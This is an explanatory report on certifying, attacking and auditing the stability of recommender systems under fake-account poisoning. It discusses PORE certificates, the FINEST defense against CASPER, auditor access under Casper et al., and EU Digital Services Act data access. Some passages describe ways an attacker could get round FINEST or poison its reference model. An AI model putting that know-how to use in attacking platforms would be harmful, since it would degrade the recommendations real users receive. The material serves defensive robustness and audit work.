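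Each certificate covers only the kind of change its theorem describes. PORE's theorem doesn't cover Cleo switching from a stove to a lamp, because Cleo is a genuine customer. A similar argument should work, since groups without Cleo are unaffected, but it would need its own bound and wouldn't protect Cleo's own list. *Certifiable Robustness to Discrete Adversarial Perturbations* deals with changes to the input features of factorisation machines, models that score combinations of features. It tries to find the worst change to up to a given number of features. Such changes happen at inference time, and PORE doesn't cover them.

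Certificates from image classification are hard to transfer to recommenders, according to the survey *Robust Recommender System* (2023), because many of them add random noise to the input. A recommender's inputs are discrete, and noise can destroy their meaning. PORE and the method by Lai and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving out users or ratings instead of altering their values. In related work on language models, *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a provably robust way to combine retrieved texts when an attacker may have corrupted some of them.

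Even within its perturbation set, PORE's floor may be far below the true worst case. The proof treats a recommender as compromised if its group contains a single fake user, although one fake account among 200 customers may hardly affect it. The proof also lets each fake user rate every item. On MovieLens 100K, that means 1,682 ratings from one account, equal to 1.7% of all genuine ratings, and a detector would easily notice such an account. Jia and colleagues suggest tightening the bound by limiting the number of ratings, as Lai and colleagues later did, or by using knowledge of each recommender's training algorithm. They also leave promotion attacks to future work, so a user with nine of ten items certified could still see an attacker's product in tenth place.

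Even a loose floor limits what every attack of a given size can do, which testing individual attacks cannot establish. If an attack with 20 fake customers replaces three of Fay's ten items, a better attack might still replace all ten. But no attack of that size, including those not yet invented, can replace more than eight if the certificate gives r = 2 for 20 fake customers.

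## Comparing, reporting and retesting

An attack result and a certificate can be compared directly only if they concern the same recommender, perturbation set and measure. In an invented example that meets all three conditions, the marketplace with 100,000 customers now runs a voting recommender like PORE's. The perturbation set B allows up to 100 fake customers with up to 20 purchases each, and stability means Jaccard@10 averaged over all customers.

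| Result | Jaccard@10 | Items shared by two lists this similar | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's best attack | 0.60 | 7 or 8 | $S^* \le 0.60$ |
| Platform's best attack | 0.35 | About 5 | $S^* \le 0.35$ |
| Certificate | 0.11 | 2 | $S^* \ge 0.11$ |

Worst-case stability therefore lies between 0.11 and 0.35, but the three results don't show where. A better attack could lower the upper bound, and a tighter proof could raise the lower bound. PORE's theorem allows each fake customer to rate any number of items, so it covers a larger set that includes B. Its lower bound therefore also holds for B.

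The rival's 0.60 describes the platform's exposure to that rival today, given its accounts, its queries and thirteen weekly retrainings. It doesn't narrow the range, because another outsider with the same means might do better, and so might the rival after a data leak. The figure still helps a platform decide how urgently to act against fake accounts, because the attack that reached 0.35 relied on knowledge the rival doesn't have.

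Results can also come out in an unexpected order. If the platform's best attack had reached only 0.70, the upper bound would be 0.60. The team would then know that its search was poor, because it could have tried the rival's change itself. A measured similarity of 0.08 would contradict the certificate, so the team should check whether the change was in B, whether the average included every customer, and whether the certificate contains an error.

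### Where the gap comes from

The platform's figure is 0.25 lower than the rival's. The rival knew less, searched less and measured less accurately. The platform can isolate each cause by improving the rival's attack one element at a time in a copy of the system.

Measurement is the easiest to check. Suppose the rival calculated 0.60 from 50 histories that it submitted before and after the attack. The team adds the same fake customers to a copy of the data, retrains and compares all 100,000 customers' lists before and after. If the average is 0.55, the attack did more damage than the rival measured, and measurement explains 0.05 of the gap. If the average is 0.65, the rival overstated the damage and 0.60 was not a valid bound.

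The team runs the attack with 13 and with 500 retrainings, each time with and without inside knowledge, to separate the effect of more search from the effect of that knowledge. It measures all four results on every customer's list. To make 500 retrainings practical, it searches with fewer voting recommenders and confirms only the best change on the full system.

| Retrainings | Without inside knowledge | With inside knowledge |
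|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 0.46 | 0.35 |

If the team adds retrainings first and knowledge second, the extra retrainings account for 0.09 of the gap and knowledge for 0.11. In the opposite order, knowledge accounts for 0.15 and the extra retrainings for only 0.05. Neither split is more correct, and knowledge matters most when a tester can try only a few changes, so the team should publish all four figures. Here, a rival with inside knowledge could reach 0.40 in thirteen retrainings, while one without it would still be at 0.46 after 500. So keeping the data and parameters secret would protect this platform more than limiting an outsider's attempts.

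The two columns may differ in method as well as knowledge, because some searches need gradients. Poor measurement can also misdirect a search that learns from feedback. To test for that, the team can run the same search twice, once with feedback from the rival's 50 histories and once with feedback from every customer. It should repeat every run with several seeds, because a difference of 0.05 may be no larger than the variation between runs.

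### Different perturbation sets

Now suppose the three figures are the same but come from different perturbation sets. The rival still adds up to 100 fake customers, but the platform deletes up to 100 genuine purchases, and the certificate covers only 20 fake customers.

| Perturbation set | Evidence | Possible range of worst-case stability |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 fake customers | Attack reaching 0.60 | 0 to 0.60 |
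| Up to 100 deletions | Attack reaching 0.35 | 0 to 0.35 |
| Up to 20 fake customers | Certificate of 0.11 | 0.11 to 1 |

Each row concerns a different minimum, so the range from 0.11 to 0.35 no longer applies to any of them. We also can't infer anything about access from the gap of 0.25 between the attacks, because deleting genuine purchases may disturb this recommender more than adding fake ones does.

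Results do carry over when one set of allowed changes contains the other. A damaging change remains available when the budget grows, so an attack result also applies to larger sets, while a certificate also applies to smaller ones. If the platform's attack had lowered stability to 0.35 with 50 fake customers, and its certificate had guaranteed at least 0.11 for 200, worst-case stability for 100 would lie between 0.11 and 0.35. If the attack had used 200 fake customers and the certificate had covered only 50, neither result would bound worst-case stability for 100.

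The comparison also fails if the certificate concerns the voting recommender and the attacks were aimed at the single model it replaced.

### What a report has to state

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, conclude that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditors had and which methods they used. Stephen Casper has no connection with the CASPER search method. For a stability test, the invented case would need at least these entries:

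| Entry | Invented case |
|---|---|
| System and date | Voting recommender, version of 1 June, with its training data and settings |
| Perturbation set | Up to 100 fake customers with 20 purchases each, added before training |
| Access | Rival: top 10 for any history. Platform: data, code and parameters |
| Search | Methods, queries and retrainings used, with the best result from each method |
| Measure | Jaccard@10, averaged over all customers; also the level that 99% of them exceed |
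| Noise floor | 0.90 between two versions trained on different random groups |
| Attack results | 0.60 on 50 histories, 0.55 on all customers; 0.35 for the platform |
| Certificate | At least 0.11, with a 0.1% chance of error |
| Accuracy | Precision@10 before and after each attack |
| Independence | Who ran and paid for the test, and what the platform refused to provide |

The report should also include unsuccessful searches. A best result of 0.35 after 500 varied attempts suggests a more thorough search than the same result after three, even though both prove the same bound. The testers should also keep the exact fake profiles so that a second team can verify the 0.35 by training on the original and the altered data, without repeating the search. These profiles are a ready-made attack that could help criminals, so the public report can omit them as long as an independent checker receives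 them.

### Retesting after a fix

If the platform changes its recommender to make the lists more stable, the earlier attack results no longer bound the new system. *FINEST* offers one such change. It takes a sequential recommender that the platform has already trained and continues the training in a way that discourages changes to its lists:

1. Before the extra training, the existing model ranks the items for every history in the training data. These are the reference lists.
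2. In every pass over the data, the method picks a random 1% of interactions. It deletes each one, replaces its item with the least popular item in the dataset, or inserts that unpopular item just before it, with equal probability.
3. The model trains to predict the next item from this altered data, with a penalty for departing from the reference lists.

A new random selection in each pass stops the model from adapting to one set of changes. Oh and colleagues apply the penalty only to histories left unchanged in that pass, since the changed ones may have no reference list.

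Let $s_j$ be the model's current score for the item in place j of the reference list. The penalty for one history is

$$P=\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\max(0,\;s_{j+1}-s_j+\lambda_1)+\sum_{j=1}^{K}\max(0,\;s_{j+K}-s_j+\lambda_2)$$

The first sum preserves the order of the top K items, and the second keeps those items above the next K. Suppose K = 2, both margins are 0.1, and the reference list begins with stove, lamp, mat and rope. The model now scores them 2.00, 2.05, 1.95 and 1.00. The lamp scores 0.05 above the stove, which adds 0.15 to the penalty once the margin is included. The mat is 0.05 below the stove, which is 0.05 short of the margin and adds that amount. The rope is more than 0.1 below the lamp and adds nothing, so the total is 0.20.

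The formula resembles the one Yue and colleagues used to train a surrogate on returned lists, except that it draws competitors from the next K places instead of at random. A random item is usually far down the list and unlikely to displace anything. The formula has no term that directly compares the items in places K and K + 1, so those two can swap without a penalty. K was 100 in the experiments, so such a swap would happen far below the ten items a user sees.

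The table shows stability after CASPER chose 0.1% of the training interactions for deletion.

| Data | Model | Jaccard@10 before FINEST | Jaccard@10 after | RBO before | RBO after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM | TiSASRec | 0.200 | 0.519 | 0.694 | 0.873 |
| LastFM | BERT4Rec | 0.316 | 0.476 | 0.754 | 0.832 |
| LastFM | LSTM | 0.172 | 0.335 | 0.700 | 0.787 |
| Foursquare | TiSASRec | 0.284 | 0.650 | 0.779 | 0.937 |
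| Foursquare | BERT4Rec | 0.357 | 0.506 | 0.796 | 0.879 |
| Foursquare | LSTM | 0.114 | 0.217 | 0.646 | 0.736 |

For TiSASRec on LastFM, two top-ten lists went from sharing roughly three items to roughly seven. For LSTM on Foursquare, the overlap rose only from about two items to between three and four, so most of the list still changed. Mean reciprocal rank, a measure of accuracy, rose by about 0.01 for all three models on LastFM.

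The ranking penalty contributed more than the simulated changes. For BERT4Rec on LastFM, removing the penalty lowered Jaccard@10 from 0.476 to 0.366, while removing the simulated changes lowered it only to 0.435. Earlier methods that train on perturbed data without preserving the lists helped much less, and none of those tested on the Foursquare LSTM got above 0.119.

FINEST also protected some models better against random deletions than against CASPER's. For LSTM on LastFM, Jaccard@10 rose to 0.590 under random deletions but only to 0.335 under CASPER's. The difference may arise because FINEST trains on random changes. A platform that retested this model only with random deletions would have missed the lower figure.

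Oh and colleagues didn't design an attack specifically against FINEST. CASPER chooses interactions based on the order of the data and ignores the extra training. An attacker who knew about FINEST could look for changes its simulations leave out. They might add whole fake profiles instead of single interactions, or insert popular items instead of the least popular one. In the 2022 study, popular replacements did slightly more damage to LSTM than unpopular ones.

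The attacker could also act before the platform creates its reference lists. If the model that supplies them has already learned from fake activity, the penalty helps preserve the attack's effects. Using an older model reduces this risk but ties today's recommendations to tastes that may have changed.

Some lists ought to change. Oh and colleagues give the example of a new user with very few interactions, each of which should affect what that user sees. A recommender that ignored its data and showed everyone the same ten items forever would have perfect stability. A retest therefore has to look for excessive stability too:

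1. Repeat the most damaging change found earlier.
2. Repeat the whole search with the same methods and number of retrainings.
3. Run a new search designed around the fix.
4. Remeasure accuracy and the noise floor.
5. Make changes that should affect the lists, such as adding ten camping purchases to a new customer's history, and check that they do.

Suppose the marketplace applies a similar fix to its recommender. The change that had lowered similarity to 0.35 now lowers it only to 0.70, but the repeated search finds a change that lowers it to 0.45, and the new search finds one that lowers it to 0.38. The upper bound on worst-case similarity has therefore risen by only 0.03, from 0.35 to 0.38. This doesn't prove that worst-case stability has improved, because the true worst case could be lower than the bound both before and after the fix. A new certificate above 0.35 would prove it, because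 the new lower bound would then exceed the old upper bound.

### How much access auditors need

This report has so far described a platform testing itself. Casper and colleagues argue that an external auditor needs more than the ability to query an AI system and view its outputs. There are far too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and finding no failure doesn't rule one out. A developer who knows the test cases can also correct the outputs for those cases without fixing the underlying problem. A recommender platform that knew an auditor's reference histories could freeze only the lists it produces for those histories.

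Casper and colleagues add that many black-box attacks are indirect versions of white-box ones. An outsider builds a substitute model and attacks that, or uses thousands of queries to estimate a gradient that an insider could calculate. The attacks on recommenders through surrogates and photo uploads fit this description. But most of their evidence comes from image and language models, and gradients don't guarantee a good search on recommenders. TracIn uses gradients and did worse than chance on LatentCross.

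Casper and colleagues also distinguish white-box access from what they call outside-the-box access. White-box access covers a model's weights, activations and gradients and the ability to fine-tune it. Outside-the-box access includes the training data, code, documentation and results of internal tests. A stability auditor needs both, because with only the weights they could test edits to a customer's history or a product's photo, but they couldn't delete a purchase from the training data and retrain.

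In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), the algorithm auditor mathbabe disputes the paper's criticisms of black-box audits. She argues that an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, and that the engineers who will fix the problem should find its cause. In mathbabe's view, an auditor paid to do both would have a reason to look for problems that are easy to fix. mathbabe also rejects the charge that these audits are guesswork, because they use all the historical data the auditor can obtain about how a system treated real people.

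That works well for questions such as whether a system has treated one group worse than another, but worst-case stability depends on changes that may never have happened. Purchase records and past recommendations can't show what Fay would have seen without Cleo's click unless someone retrains the recommender. An auditor with all the historical data also already has gray-box access in a stability test.

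*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a position between the two. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because the outputs come from the system people use, and leaves open when auditors need more. For stability, the access needed depends on the claim. Ranked lists are enough to confirm that a particular attack worked on the lists the auditor saw. Finding an attack close to the worst case usually requires the data and the ability to retrain. Verifying a PORE certificate also requires the vote counts.

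### Secrecy, privacy and cost

The main objection to deeper access is that auditors could leak a company's model or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues describe several safeguards. Auditors could run tests through a remote interface while the model's parameters stay on the company's servers. They could develop tests on a mock model and mock data, then submit them to be run on the real versions. They could also work at the company's premises, as more than 300 International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites. Confidentiality contracts and conflict-of-interest rules could bind them, as they already bind financial auditors.

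A stability test suits the remote arrangement well because the auditor doesn't need the parameters. They can submit a set of changes, have the platform retrain, and receive one average similarity for each change. To check that the platform is running the tests honestly, the auditor can include some changes twice, which should give consistent results, and some requests that change nothing, which should match the noise floor.

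Privacy is harder to protect in a recommender than in many other systems because the training data record what individuals bought, watched or read. Removing names may not be enough, since Calandrino and colleagues inferred individual users' activity from public lists of related items. Publishing Fay's lists before and after a deletion could reveal something about Cleo. Averages over many customers carry much less risk, but a report on the worst-hit customer needs more care.

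Retraining makes an audit much slower than an ordinary review. 500 retrainings take about three and a half days at ten minutes each, or about 16 months at a day each, unless the platform runs them in parallel. An auditor who can run only a few can use them on the best candidates from the platform's own tests, plus a random sample to check whether those tests missed something obvious.

### What the Digital Services Act provides

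The EU's Digital Services Act gives outsiders some of this access to the largest platforms. According to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026), the Act's risk-management rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The invented marketplace is far too small for these rules to apply.

Article 34 requires these companies to assess the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning and use of their services. De Toni, Consonni and colleagues (2026) point out in *With a Little Help From My Friends* that this assessment must include intentional manipulation, and they present their study as an example of an audit before deployment. They study a recommender that uses "Not Interested" clicks to limit how much unwanted content people see. Coordinated clicks make the system overestimate the risk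 of showing unwanted content and filter more strictly for everyone. In simulations with data from the video platform Kuaishou, a coordinated 1% of users reduced the quality of other people's recommendations, measured by nDCG, by up to 20%.

The attack only recalculates the filter's threshold, without retraining the recommender, and the study measures recommendation quality instead of similarity between lists, so its 20% can't be compared with a Jaccard figure from a poisoning test. The study does show how a guarantee about one property can hide damage to another. The coordinated clicks strengthened the system's formal limit on unwanted content while making its recommendations worse.

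Article 37 requires an independent audit every year, which the Council of the EU describes as an assessment of compliance with the law. The law firm Freshfields says auditors also evaluate whether a platform's measures against the risks it has identified are adequate and effective. If a platform names manipulation by fake accounts as a risk, an auditor could reasonably ask for evidence that its defences work, including attack results, but passing the audit would not certify that the recommender is stable.

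Regulators have stronger powers. Under Article 40, they can demand an explanation of a recommender's design, logic, functioning and testing. Freshfields also notes that Article 72 lets the European Commission order access to a platform's databases and algorithms.

Article 40 gives researchers two kinds of access, which the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain. Researchers who are independent of commercial interests and meet conditions on funding disclosure and data security can obtain data that is publicly accessible on the platform. To see non-public data, they must also belong to a research organisation, promise to publish their results free of charge and be approved as "vetted researchers". The national authority in the country where the platform is established decides on each application. Applications opened on 29 October 2025, when the delegated act on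 data access came into force.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), vetted researchers can request data such as individual engagement histories, the data used to personalise recommendations and the results of A/B tests, in which a platform shows different versions of a feature to different users. Platforms should also supply documentation such as changelogs and descriptions of the system's architecture. The authority can require researchers to work in a secure environment, which must then have enough computing power for the project.

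This could give a researcher much of the gray-box access that a stability test needs. With the interaction data and a description of the architecture, they could train a close copy of the recommender and test deletions on it. However, the examples don't include model parameters or a right to have the platform retrain its own system on altered data. Without such retraining, the researcher's bounds would apply only to their copy. The examples aren't exhaustive, so a researcher could still apply for more.

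The project must also concern a systemic risk in the EU or a measure against one. Unstable recommendations aren't on the Act's list of risks, which includes illegal content, discrimination and harm to elections, consumers or minors. A researcher would have to connect instability to one of these risks, for instance by testing whether a few fake accounts can get illegal content into many people's recommendations.

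The authority has 80 working days to decide on an application, or longer in justified cases. A platform that retrains weekly would replace its model about 16 times in those 80 days. The platform may then ask the authority to amend the request because it lacks the data or because access would create significant vulnerabilities. Commercial considerations can justify stricter security but not an automatic refusal. If the platform rejects the authority's decision on the amendment, it can propose voluntary mediation at its own expense, which may last up to another 40 working days.

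By October 2025, the Commission had preliminarily found that X, Meta and TikTok were failing to give researchers adequate access even to public data, and AliExpress had made binding commitments after a similar investigation.

### Auditing through the app

An auditor without special access can create accounts and observe what the platform recommends to them. *AuditAgent* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes using language models to run such accounts. A human auditor first demonstrates basic actions, such as searching, scrolling and tapping a video. The model running each account is given a set of interests, searches for matching content and reacts to it until the platform has built a profile. Next, the model browses the home page and records every recommendation. Unlike a fixed script, it can cope when the page layout changes and can choose content that fits its assigned interests.

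AuditAgent measures three risks, but not instability. It detects a filter bubble when the share of recommendations on an account's favourite topics rises too far. It detects unfairness when an account consumes two topics equally but the platform recommends one much more than the other. It flags possible misuse of data when recommendations barely change after a user opts out of personalisation. Su and colleagues describe the system and its formulas but report no experimental results.

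These measures could miss complete instability. If the platform replaces ten camping videos with ten different camping videos, the topic shares stay the same while Jaccard@10 falls to 0. A stability auditor would need to record the individual items and their order.

The accounts would also have to behave differently from AuditAgent's, which keep watching and liking content while they monitor the platform and so change their own recommendations. To measure the effect of fake customers, an auditor could build up a group of reference accounts and then stop all activity on them except viewing the recommendations. A second group would carry out the attack. The auditor would compare the reference accounts' lists before and after the next retraining, then compare that change with the changes in earlier weeks without an attack.
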